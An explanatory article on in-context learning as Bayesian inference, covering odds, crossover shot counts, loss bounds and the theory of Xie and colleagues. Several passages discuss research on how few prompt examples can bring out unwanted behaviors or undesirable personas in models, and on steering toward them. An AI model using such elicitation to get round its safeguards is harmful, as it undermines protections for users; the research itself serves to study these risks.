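# In-context learning as Bayesian inference, and what the number of examples says about a model's prior

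## What does it mean to treat the examples in a prompt as evidence?

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behavior caused by examples in its prompt, with no change to the model itself. If a prompt gives a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word, the model will usually supply the French for it. Examples also affect manner and opinion, so after a page of answers from a surly speaker, another surly answer becomes more likely. One family of theories treats each example as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. These theories use Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising beliefs given new evidence, to predict how the model's behavior should shift as the number of examples grows.

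### Models, prompts and shots

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it is spread over many tokens after "My favorite city is". To produce a longer reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

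The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its neural network. Developers set the weights in two broad stages. The first is pretraining, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as exposure to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. This produces a base model, which developers refine in the second stage, post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen datasets; in reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalize the ones they don't. Chat assistants are post-trained models. When a user later types in a question, the weights don't change.

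The prompt is that question plus any text before it. A shot is one worked example in the prompt, and n is the number of shots. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularized these terms when it introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested the model with no shots, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2% across the three conditions, with no change to its weights.

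In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognizes a pattern from its training. The Bayesian account is closer to recognition. It starts from a set of hypotheses, each a hidden description of the kind of text or speaker the model is continuing. Other authors call these hypotheses "latent concepts", "tasks" or "components". A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of "news topics", a concept that covers which words occur, how the articles are formatted, and how a story relates to its topic label.

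A single shot can therefore provide several kinds of evidence at once. The same post describes an experiment on 12 models where researchers replaced the correct answers in the shots with random ones from the allowed set. Performance barely fell, which makes sense if the format, the inputs and the range of answers were already enough to identify the task. But the pairing of question and answer can matter too. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, a review of the early literature, reports an experiment where researchers flipped every label. Large models followed the flipped labels, while small ones kept to the associations they had from training.

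### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior of a hypothesis, written ρ, is its probability before any shot. The posterior is its probability after the shots. The arithmetic is easier in odds, which divide the probability of a hypothesis by the probability of its alternatives, so that the prior odds are ρ/(1−ρ) and a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

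The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in their MIT course notes *Bayesian Updating*, apply Bayes' rule to a medical screening test. The disease affects 0.5% of people, and the test is positive for 99% of those who have it and 2% of those who do not. A positive result is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of disease by a likelihood ratio of about 50. Yet the final odds are only about 1 to 4, because they began at 1 to 199. Someone who saw only the final odds could not tell how much they depended on the test and how much on the starting odds.

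A coin puzzle shows how the rule applies to several observations. Suppose a bag holds seventeen coins that look alike. One, coin A, lands heads 80% of the time. The other sixteen are of type B and land heads 40% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The prior odds that it is coin A are 1 to 16. Heads is twice as probable with A as with B (0.8 against 0.4), so each head doubles the odds. Tails is a third as probable (0.2 against 0.6), so each tail divides the odds by three.

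| Toss | Odds of coin A | Log odds | Probability of coin A | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1/16 | −2.77 | 5.9% | 42% |
| heads | 1/8 | −2.08 | 11% | 44% |
| heads | 1/4 | −1.39 | 20% | 48% |
| tails | 1/12 | −2.48 | 7.7% | 43% |
| heads | 1/6 | −1.79 | 14% | 46% |
| heads | 1/3 | −1.10 | 25% | 50% |
| heads | 2/3 | −0.41 | 40% | 56% |
| heads | 4/3 | +0.29 | 57% | 63% |

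The third column holds the natural logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + the sum of ln(likelihood ratio) over the tosses

A head adds 0.69 to the total and a tail subtracts 1.10, whatever the total was before. The same evidence changes the probability by uneven amounts. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, follows a hypothesis that starts at 50% through five observations, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, in shrinking steps, while the log odds rise by the same amount each time. The explainer also notes that a prior of exactly zero has log odds of minus infinity, so no amount of evidence can change it.

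The sum assumes conditional independence, which means that once the hypothesis is fixed, one observation carries no information about the next. Early observations can still change the forecast for later ones, as another of Orloff and Bloom's examples shows. A drawer holds five dice, with 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone picks one at random and rolls a 7. That rules out the two smallest dice and raises the chance of an 11 on the second roll from 2.7% to 3.7%, although the die itself hasn't changed. On the Bayesian account, in-context learning looks much like this. The model's weights stay fixed, as the die does, and the forecast changes because earlier examples in the prompt have favored some hypotheses over others.

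### From coins to speakers

Now suppose the prompt is a list of yes/no questions with answers, such as "Would you leave a steady job to start a company? Yes." Each question with its answer is one shot. The hypothesis is that the answers come from a speaker who enjoys risk, and the alternative is that they come from a more cautious speaker. Say the risk-taker gives the bold answer 80% of the time and the cautious speaker gives it 40% of the time. If the prior odds of the risk-taker are again 1 to 16, every line of the table still applies, with bold answers in place of heads and cautious ones in place of tails. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) sets up the problem for real language models in the same form, using the posterior odds of one concept against another as the number of examples grows.

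The last column of the table is the one an experimenter can observe. It is the posterior predictive, the forecast that results when each hypothesis makes its own prediction and counts in proportion to its posterior:

P(answer | shots) = Σ P(answer | h) × P(h | shots), summed over the hypotheses h

After the sixth toss this gives 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.56. With no examples, the bold answer has a probability of 42%, although the probability that the speaker is a risk-taker is only 5.9%, because cautious speakers often give the bold answer too. So the rate at which a model shows a behavior unprompted is not its prior for the corresponding kind of speaker.

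A model might also follow whichever hypothesis currently has the highest posterior, instead of averaging over all of them. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, call this model selection and argue that GPT-3.5 does something similar. They showed it sequences of coin flips that repeated a simple pattern and asked whether a random process had produced them. As the sequence got longer, the answer changed abruptly from a confident "random" to a confident "non-random". They argue that averaging would give a gradual change, but it can also give an abrupt one if each flip provides enough evidence, so a steep curve alone doesn't show which method the model uses. For example, if a fixed pattern predicts every flip with certainty and a fair coin predicts it with probability one half, each flip doubles the odds of the pattern, and averaging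 raises its probability from 10% to 90% in six or seven flips.

Researchers usually report the forecast as a negative log-likelihood:

negative log-likelihood = −ln P(answer | prompt)

The negative logarithm of the answer's probability is zero when the model gives the answer a probability of one, and it grows as the answer becomes less probable. In the table, its value for heads falls from 0.86 before any toss to 0.46 after the seventh. An in-context learning curve is a plot of the probability, or of its negative logarithm, against n.

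One more quantity describes how fast the evidence comes in. A head adds 0.69 to the log odds of coin A, but even coin A lands tails one time in five, so its average toss is worth less than that. The average is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the two distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)], summed over the possible outcomes x

Here P is the distribution that produces the data and Q is its rival. For the coins, the KL divergence is 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 1.10, or about 0.33 per toss. If the two coins behaved identically, it would be zero, and no number of tosses could distinguish them. The order of P and Q also matters. When a B coin is tossed, evidence for B builds up at about 0.38 per toss. For shots instead of tosses, this average is the evidence per shot, written Δ. The Stanford AI Lab post uses a KL divergence as the "signal" in a prompt and compares it with the "noise"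 that arises because stringing unrelated examples together makes text unlike anything in the training data.

### Behavior that looks Bayesian, and beliefs inside the model

People who call in-context learning Bayesian may mean either of two things. The as-if reading is that a model's output probabilities change with the examples in the prompt as the Bayesian formulas predict, whatever happens inside the network. The internal reading adds that something in the network represents the probabilities of the hypotheses and updates them as the examples come in.

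*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explicitly treats models as if they were doing Bayesian inference. It uses rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains a learner's behavior as the best available under limits on computation. Bigelow and colleagues also worked from outputs alone. Their approach is practical because it applies to commercial models whose weights nobody outside the company can inspect.

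Even the as-if reading requires more than correct answers. The Gradient reports Gabriel Poesia's objection that an ideal Bayesian predictor would make the fewest possible errors, but a model that makes equally few errors need not behave like that predictor. An error count depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, so it can't show whether the model gives every answer the probability that Bayes' rule requires.

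A fair test of the as-if reading also has to follow a model through a whole series of examples, because one matching probability doesn't settle the matter. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a coin with one head in two tosses to a coin with twenty heads in forty. An observer with no initial leaning gives heads a probability of one half in both cases, but one more head moves the first forecast to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. The paper tests nine open-weight models by giving them evidence about a coin and then adding new tosses. For an ideal observer, 64 earlier tosses should weigh as much as 64 new ones, whatever form they arrive in. In these models, they weighed as much as 20 to 53 new tosses when the prompt listed them one by one, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals.

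Evidence for the internal reading comes mostly from small networks that researchers trained on artificial problems with known answers. The most direct case is *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), which reports that small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) closely tracked the exact posterior on two such problems. The researchers then disabled the networks' attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, one at a time. A single head in the first layer mattered far more than the rest, and they interpret it as the part that lays out the hypotheses. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found a cruder representation of belief in 45 trained networks. It was an internal direction with three values, compared with five for the correct belief. The direction registered whether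 the evidence pointed for or against a hypothesis, or was evenly split, but not how much evidence there was.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a large model reading ordinary prose. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper, accepts that trained networks can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but denies that the theory is a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts.

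In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to state their probabilities and found that the answers generally broke Bayes' rule, though models that could reason at length and run code did far better. This is evidence against the idea that a model can report internal probabilities that it updates correctly. It is weaker evidence against the view that next-token probabilities behave as if the model were doing Bayesian inference, because a model's stated beliefs can differ from its next-token probabilities. In the smaller models that Li and colleagues tested, a written-out record of tosses had little effect on the estimate the model stated, yet in one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, the same record strongly shifted the probability the model assigned to the next toss.

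Inferring a model's prior from example counts requires only the as-if reading, in which the prior is the number that makes the formulas fit the model's outputs, whether or not any part of the network stores it. The coin puzzle shows why this inference is tempting. If the bag had held a thousand B coins instead of sixteen, the log odds of coin A would have started much lower, and it would have taken more heads to bring them up to even. With a language model, an experimenter isn't told the prior and can only add examples and watch the answers change. If examples are evidence, does the number needed to bring out a behavior measure how improbable that behavior was under the model's prior?

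## How could the number of examples reveal a model's prior odds?

Suppose every shot adds the same amount of evidence. The number of shots it takes to bring a hypothesis up to even odds then depends on how far below even it started and how much each shot adds. With a prior of ρ and evidence per shot of Δ, the log odds after n shots are

ln(posterior odds) = ln(ρ/(1−ρ)) + nΔ

The crossover count, n*, is the number of shots at which the hypothesis and its alternatives become equally probable. At that point the odds are 1 and the log odds are zero, so

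n* = ln((1−ρ)/ρ) / Δ

The top of the fraction is the logarithm of the prior odds against the hypothesis. In the coin puzzle, those odds were 16 to 1 and each toss of coin A shifted the log odds by 0.33 on average, so the formula predicts a crossover after about 8 tosses. In the table, the crossover came on the seventh toss. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives a longer formula, which reduces to this one if later examples count as much as earlier ones and nobody alters the model's internal activations.

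### A worked example

Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and the demonstrated answer has probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 under its only rival. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.) Each shot multiplies the odds in favor of the hypothesis by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so Δ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The prior odds are 999 to 1 against, and ln 999 ≈ 6.91, so the crossover comes after about 6.91/0.405 ≈ 17 shots.

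If the hypothesis is a thousand times less probable, at 1 in 1,000,000, the logarithm of the odds against it only doubles, to 13.82, and the crossover moves to about 34 shots.

| Shots | Probability of the hypothesis (prior 1 in 1,000) | Probability of the demonstrated answer | Probability of the hypothesis (prior 1 in 1,000,000) | Probability of the demonstrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 60.0% | 0.0001% | 60.0% |
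| 10 | 5.5% | 61.6% | 0.006% | 60.0% |
| 17 | 49.7% | 74.9% | 0.1% | 60.0% |
| 20 | 76.9% | 83.1% | 0.3% | 60.1% |
| 30 | 99.5% | 89.8% | 16.1% | 64.8% |
| 34 | 99.9% | 90.0% | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 87.5% |

The right-hand columns follow the same curve as the left-hand ones, but 17 shots later. This is because 17 shots raise the odds of the rarer hypothesis from 1 in a million to 1 in a thousand, where the other hypothesis started.

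At the crossover, the demonstrated answer has a probability of about 75%, halfway between its floor of 60% and its ceiling of 90%. An experimenter who counted shots until the answer became more likely than not would stop at zero, because the answer already has a 60% probability under the rival hypothesis. A stricter threshold also increases the count, since raising the hypothesis's probability from 50% to 99% takes about 11 more shots, whatever the prior was.

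The count also depends on how the experimenter picks the shots. In the table, every shot shows the demonstrated answer. If the experimenter instead sampled answers from the hypothetical speaker, one in ten shots would show the other answer, and each of those would divide the odds by four (0.1 against 0.4). The average evidence per shot would drop to 0.23, and the expected crossover would move from 17 shots to about 31, even though the model and its prior had not changed.

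### Why a count alone does not give the prior

To calculate the prior odds from the number of shots at the crossover, n*, an experimenter raises the likelihood ratio per shot to the power of n*. If the crossover is at 17 shots and each shot has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the prior odds were about 985 to 1 against (the exact crossover for 999 to 1 is slightly above 17). If each shot has a ratio of 3, the same 17 shots imply odds of about 129 million to 1. The experimenter therefore needs to know the likelihood ratio as well as the number of shots.

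Statisticians have inferred priors from counts before, in cases where they knew the likelihood ratio. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 imagined someone guessing random digits from 0 to 9. If extrasensory perception makes every guess correct and luck makes one guess in ten correct, each success multiplies the odds of extrasensory perception by 10. A person who would reach even odds after three successes must have started at 1 to 1,000, and one who would need twenty must have started at 1 to 10²⁰. Good called this the device of imaginary results and intended it to help people discover their own priors.

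Held and colleagues mention the objection that running Bayes' rule in reverse lets people pick whatever prior yields the conclusion they want. This is less of a worry with a language model, because the experimenter measures the model's posterior odds instead of choosing them. The difficulty is the likelihood ratio. Good could set it at exactly 10 because there are ten digits, but experimenters can't set how probable a language model's rival hypotheses make a given answer.

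*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) finds the same trade-off in how long a prompt must be to bring out an unwanted behavior. Its formula for the length in sentences also has the logarithm of the prior, ln(1/ρ), in the numerator and the evidence per sentence in the denominator. A less probable behavior may therefore need a shorter prompt if it is easier to distinguish from the rest of what the model does. For models in the Llama family, the paper suggests that ln(1/ρ) could lie between 18 and 30, which corresponds to priors between 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion, with 5 to 20 units of evidence per sentence. The extremes of those ranges put the crossover between one and six sentences. These estimates are rough, since Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the model's actual components and instead used copies fine-tuned to show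 the behavior, but they illustrate how a very short prompt can bring out a behavior with a tiny prior.

Real counts are ambiguous in the same way. In *Belief Dynamics*, Llama-3.1-8B had a later crossover for a narcissistic persona than for four other undesirable personas. A lower prior would explain this, but the paper suggests that the narcissism examples carry a weaker signal, because activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal activations to push it toward a trait, also had less effect on that persona. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B took up the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. It may have started with higher priors for these personas, or it may have drawn more evidence from each example.

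### What the whole curve adds

An experimenter who measures the answer at every number of shots has more to go on than the crossover. Consider the two readings of 17 shots again. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the hypothesis takes about 11 shots to climb from 10% to 90%. With a ratio of 3 it takes 4. Both curves have their midpoint at 17, but the second is much steeper, and the steepness supplies the missing quantity. Under this model the log odds rise in a straight line whose slope is Δ, so multiplying both sides of the crossover formula by Δ gives

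ln((1−ρ)/ρ) = n* × Δ = midpoint × steepness

where steepness means the rise in the log odds of the hypothesis per shot.

The left half of the table shows how this would work. At 10 shots, the answer has a probability of 61.6%. That is 5.5% of the way from the floor to the ceiling, so the hypothesis has a probability of 5.5% and log odds of −2.85. At 20 shots, the same calculation gives the hypothesis a probability of 76.9% and log odds of +1.20. The log odds rose by 4.05 over ten shots, or 0.405 per shot. Extending the line back to zero shots gives log odds of −6.91, which matches the correct prior odds of 999 to 1 against.

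Because this calculation gives the logarithm of the prior odds, small errors can change the inferred odds a good deal. If the experimenter put the floor at 61% instead of 60%, the same two measurements would imply prior odds of about 6,300 to 1. If the midpoint is correct, a 10% error in the steepness changes the inferred odds by a factor of about two when the midpoint is 17, and about four when it is 34.

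It might seem that the floor and ceiling could supply the evidence per shot by themselves, since ln(0.9/0.6) is exactly Δ in the example. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, use a formula that shows why this fails for real prompts. Write a for the probability of the demonstrated answer under the hypothesis and b for its probability under the rival. Then

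P(answer | n shots) = [ρa^(Kn+1) + (1−ρ)b^(Kn+1)] / [ρa^(Kn) + (1−ρ)b^(Kn)]

With K = 1, this reproduces the table. But a shot may consist of many tokens, and some shots are more informative than others, so Arora and colleagues let K vary to fit the data. The evidence per shot becomes K × ln(a/b). In the example, setting K to 0.1 would move the crossover from 17 shots to 170 without changing the floor, the ceiling or the prior. The steepness would fall to a tenth of its value, so multiplying the crossover by the steepness would still give the right prior.

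Arora and colleagues note that the curve used to fit such a formula directly shows, at best, the probability each hypothesis gives to its own examples. It doesn't directly show the probabilities that rival hypotheses give to those examples, so a fit can easily get these wrong while still matching the curve.

In the worked example, the beginning of the curve is nearly useless for estimating the prior. With no shots, the answer has a probability of 0.6003 if the prior is 1 in 1,000 and 0.6000 if it is 1 in 1,000,000. It would take more than two million sampled answers to make the typical sampling error as small as that difference. Reading the probability directly from the model removes the sampling error, but the experimenter would still have to know the rival's probability of 0.6 to four decimal places.

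Suppose instead that the hypothesis alone decides the answer, so that a speaker of the right kind always gives it and any other speaker never does. The probability of the answer then equals the probability of the hypothesis, and its value with no shots is the prior. *Belief Dynamics* makes this assumption for its yes/no persona questions. Under this assumption, a model that gives the persona's answer 2% of the time unprompted has a prior of 2%, and the number of shots needed to reach the crossover gives the evidence per shot, Δ. A crossover at 17 shots would put Δ at 0.23.

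Taken literally, though, the assumption that rival speakers never give the answer means that a single example of it would rule them all out, so the number of examples couldn't reveal the prior odds. The paper avoids this by letting each example add only a limited amount of evidence. In effect, it weighs the examples as if the rival sometimes gave the answer, but predicts the next one as if the rival never did. That may be a reasonable approximation when the rival hardly ever gives the answer, but it fails in the worked example, where the rival gives it 60% of the time.

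The calculations so far also assume a single rival hypothesis. Suppose the example had a third hypothesis with a prior of 1%, under which the demonstrated answer has a probability of 0.85. The answer curve would reach its midpoint after about 13 shots, mostly because the third hypothesis becomes more probable than the common one. The original hypothesis wouldn't overtake the third until about shot 40, when the curve would be almost flat. An experimenter who used the curve's rise to estimate a prior would be measuring the prior of the original and third hypotheses combined, which is close to 1%.

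### The surprise budget

There is another way to get at the prior, and it doesn't require knowing the evidence per shot. It uses the model's loss, meaning its negative log-likelihood, added up over the whole prompt. A Bayesian predictor that averages over hypotheses gives a text x the probability

M(x) = Σ P(h) × P(x | h), summed over the hypotheses h

No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term. For a hypothesis H with prior ρ,

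M(x) ≥ ρ × P(x | H)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x | H) + ln(1/ρ)

The left side is the total loss of the Bayesian mixture, and the first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor that knew from the start that H was true. The mixture's total loss can therefore exceed that predictor's by at most ln(1/ρ) over the whole text. Hutter (2007) sets out this argument in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* and shows that, for text generated by H, the expected excess loss is between zero and ln(1/ρ), however long the text is. A prior of 1 in 1,000 thus limits the expected excess loss to 6.9 units, and a prior of 1 in 1,000,000 limits it to 13.8.

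Hutter shows that if H predicts every token with certainty, the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong continuations also add up to no more than ln(1/ρ) over an endless text. A mixture that gave H one chance in a million and sampled a guess at every step would make fewer than 14 wrong guesses on average over the entire text.

Turned around, the inequality limits the prior. If S is the excess loss summed over the prompt, then

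ρ ≤ e^(−S)

In the worked example, the mixture's log loss on the first demonstrated answer is 0.41 higher than the informed predictor's. This excess adds up to 4.0 after 10 shots, which shows that the prior on the informed predictor was at most 1.8%. After 17 shots the total is 6.2, which lowers the upper bound to 0.2%. By 40 shots it has leveled off at 6.9, which gives a bound of 0.1%, the true prior. Stronger evidence would make the excess level off sooner, but at the same total. If the rival gave the answer a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the crossover would come after about 6 shots instead of 17, and the excess would still level off at 6.9.

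The result is only an upper limit because several hypotheses may contribute to the prediction. If a thousand kinds of speaker would all answer these questions in the same way, and each has a prior of 1 in 1,000,000, their combined prior is 1 in 1,000 and the excess loss levels off at 6.9. Each one is a thousand times less probable than that loss suggests. The limit also holds on average if we count only the loss on the answers, not the questions, but it will be looser if the questions contain evidence too.

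The experimenter has to know how well the informed predictor would do, and errors in that estimate accumulate. If someone took the ceiling to be 92% when it was really 90%, every shot would add a spurious 0.022 to the excess, and after 100 shots the calculated limit on the prior would be nine times too low. The derivation also holds only for a predictor that is a Bayesian mixture. A network may predict an example badly because the material is difficult for it, and adding that loss to S would make the prior look smaller than it was.

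The fixed budget also depends on H having a positive prior probability. If the speaker's rate of bold answers could be any number between 0 and 1, no exact rate has a positive prior probability, only a density. For this case, Hutter gives a bound that keeps growing with the length of the text, by about half the logarithm of n for each adjustable number. With one adjustable number, going from 10 shots to 1,000 adds about 2.3 to the bound. The growth is slow, but the sum no longer levels off at a value that reveals the prior.

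### Comparing two models

People often use shot counts to compare how disposed two models are to a behavior. Comparing the models' crossovers is valid if both see the same examples, each example carries the same evidence, Δ, for both, and the hypothesis has the same alternatives in both. The difference between their log prior odds is then Δ times the difference between their counts. If Δ is unknown, we can only infer the ratio of the two log odds from the counts. A model that needs twice as many examples might have started at a million to one against the hypothesis where the other started at a thousand to one, or at 100 to 1 where the other started at 10 to 1.

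Using the same examples is easy, but it doesn't guarantee the other two conditions. Suppose the first model is the one from the worked example, with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a crossover at 17 shots. In the second model, the hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 1,000,000, and the rival hypothesis is a speaker who almost always refuses and gives the demonstrated answer only 5% of the time. Each shot multiplies the second model's odds by 18, so it crosses over after about 5 shots, sooner than the first model even though its prior is a thousand times lower.

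The evidence per example does seem to differ between models. Wolf and colleagues estimated that the evidence per sentence was about five times larger in a chat model trained on human feedback than in its pretrained counterpart, for both behaviors they tried. If two models differed by that factor and had the same crossover, prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against in the model with less evidence per sentence would correspond to 10¹⁵ to 1 against in the other. Arora and colleagues fitted their formula to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about narcissism, K was 0.109 for the base model and 0.026 for the tuned one, but on a set of harmful requests it was 0.015 for the base model and 0.035 for the tuned one. K is only one factor in the evidence per shot, so these values don't show which model learned more from each example. They are still reason enough not to compare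 raw example counts directly across models.

Comparisons within a single model are more reliable, at least if the experimenter can change the prior without changing anything else. *Belief Dynamics* treats activation steering as such a change. In its account, a steering vector adds the same constant to the log odds at every number of shots. This has the same effect as changing the prior, so the curve moves left or right. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5 per shot, a crossover that came five shots earlier would mean that steering had multiplied the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. This works only within a limited range of steering strengths, because very strong steering degraded the models' behavior until their yes/no answers approached chance, even after many examples.

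## Why would training on text produce something like Bayesian inference?

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights only to reduce the average negative log-likelihood of the next token. Nobody programs in Bayes' rule, but if the training text has the right structure, the predictor with the lowest possible average follows it.

### The predictor with the lowest loss

Suppose every training document came about in two steps. Chance first picked a hypothesis h, such as a topic or an author, with probability P(h). It then picked a text according to the probabilities that h gives to each possible text. The network sees only the text. Let s be the beginning of a document, p(x | s) the frequency with which token x comes next, and q(x | s) the probability the network gives to x. The network's average loss after s is

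−Σ p(x | s) ln q(x | s) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), summed over the possible tokens x

H(p) is the entropy of the next token, which the network can't change. Even a perfect predictor would have this much loss, because the text is partly unpredictable. The KL divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the network reproduces p(x | s). Since each document is generated from a hidden hypothesis, p(x | s) is the posterior predictive, the average of the hypotheses' forecasts weighted by their posterior probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, make this argument for language models and note that it doesn't depend on the network's design.

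Suppose someone draws a coin from the bag of seventeen, tosses it eight times, records the results as a string, puts the coin back, and does this millions of times. Among the strings that begin with two heads, the third toss is heads 48% of the time, which is the Bayesian forecast in the table. A network trained on the strings would lower its loss by matching that frequency, even if nobody told it that the bag held two types of coin.

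The argument identifies the ideal predictor but doesn't show that training produces it. Only experiments can settle whether real models update this way. Networks have limited capacity and are trained on a limited amount of text. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error by a sum of terms, some of which shrink as the network gets deeper and others as the training text gets longer. The bound applies to the average error over the training text, which can be small even when errors on rare material are large. Suppose a hypothesis accounts for one document in a million. If a network ignored it and its loss on each such document rose by 1,000 units, its average loss per document would rise by only 0.001. Training therefore does the least to correct a network's prior when the right prior is very small.

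Another difficulty is that many prompts look like nothing in the training text. Zhang and colleagues assume that no prompt is more than κ times as common in use as in pretraining, and their bound on the error grows in proportion to κ. A list of unrelated questions and answers may be so rare in ordinary text that κ is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

### Prompts that resemble no document

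Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) address this mismatch in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states and produces a token at each one, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. In a short biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". A hypothesis, which Xie and colleagues call a concept, is a table of the probabilities of moving between states. Each document is generated from a single hypothesis, so a good predictor has to infer it from the early sentences.

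A prompt might have "Albert Einstein was German" on the first line, "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" on the second and "Marie Curie was" on the third. In the biographies, an occupation usually follows a nationality, but in the prompt another person's name does. These transitions are improbable even under the correct hypothesis. If some wrong hypothesis made them less improbable, every additional example would add misleading evidence for it.

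The distinguishability condition says when the correct hypothesis will win anyway. Call it h*, and let each shot have k tokens. The condition requires that for every other hypothesis h,

Σ KL_j(h*‖h) > ε_start + ε_delim, summed over the tokens j = 1 to k

The left side is the signal that the Stanford AI Lab post describes, which is the average evidence for h* over h from the tokens inside one shot. KL_j is the contribution of the j-th token given the ones before it. The right side is the noise, an upper limit on the misleading evidence that the joins between shots can add. ε_start accounts for shots that begin in a hidden state where documents rarely begin. ε_delim accounts for the delimiter, a token such as a line break that separates the shots, and is larger when wrong hypotheses can make delimiters more probable than h* does.

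Suppose, using invented numbers, that each token provides 0.5 units of evidence and the joins can remove up to 3 units per shot. A four-token shot provides only 2 units, so the condition fails. An eight-token shot provides 4 units, for a net gain of at least 1. In-context learning might still work with four-token shots, since 3 units is the worst case.

The main theorem is that if h* is distinguishable, the model's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under h* as the number of examples grows without limit. In that limit, no predictor could make fewer errors on average. The theorem assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that h* is one of the hypotheses in it.

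The proof compares the weight of each rival in the posterior predictive with the weight of h*:

weight of h / weight of h* = [P(h)/P(h*)] × e^(nr)

Here r is the log-likelihood ratio of h to h* for the whole prompt, divided by the number of shots, n. If the shots were independent, r would converge to a negative value by the law of large numbers, and the size of that value is the signal. But in a hidden Markov model, the state at the end of one shot affects the beginning of the next. Only certain hidden states produce delimiters, so a delimiter narrows down the current state and weakens the link to earlier shots. Xie and colleagues can then treat the prompt's probability as a product of separate shot probabilities, with a bounded error for each shot. Those errors make up the noise. If the signal is larger than the noise for every rival h, r stays negative and e^(nr) shrinks to zero as n grows,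 leaving only h*.

The ratio of the priors appears once in this formula, while every shot adds evidence. Any positive prior is therefore enough in the limit, but the theorem does not give the number of shots a low prior would require. The proof also suggests that Δ, the evidence per shot in the crossover formula, has to be corrected for evidence that the joins add or remove. Awkward formatting could therefore increase the crossover count even if the prior stays the same.

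Some rival hypotheses may be too similar to h* to satisfy the condition. For that case, Xie and colleagues show under further assumptions that the upper bound on the extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. Hypotheses that are hard to distinguish tend to give similar answers, so confusing them adds less error.

### A small world with known priors

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, the Generative In-Context learning dataset. Each hidden state combines one of 10 entities with one of 10 properties, much as a biography combines a person with a nationality, and a fixed table gives the token for each combination. The entity usually stays the same between tokens, while the hypothesis determines how the property changes. They sampled 1,000 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens, from five hypotheses, each with a prior of one fifth. The dataset comes in versions with vocabularies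 of 50, 100 and 150 meaningless letter strings.

The researchers trained transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers, along with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. They then gave the networks prompts with 0 to 64 shots of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens each. Accuracy generally rose with both the number and the length of the shots, as the theory predicts. With 64 shots of 10 tokens, the results were:

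| Network | Weights | Accuracy, vocabulary of 50 | Accuracy, vocabulary of 100 | Accuracy, vocabulary of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

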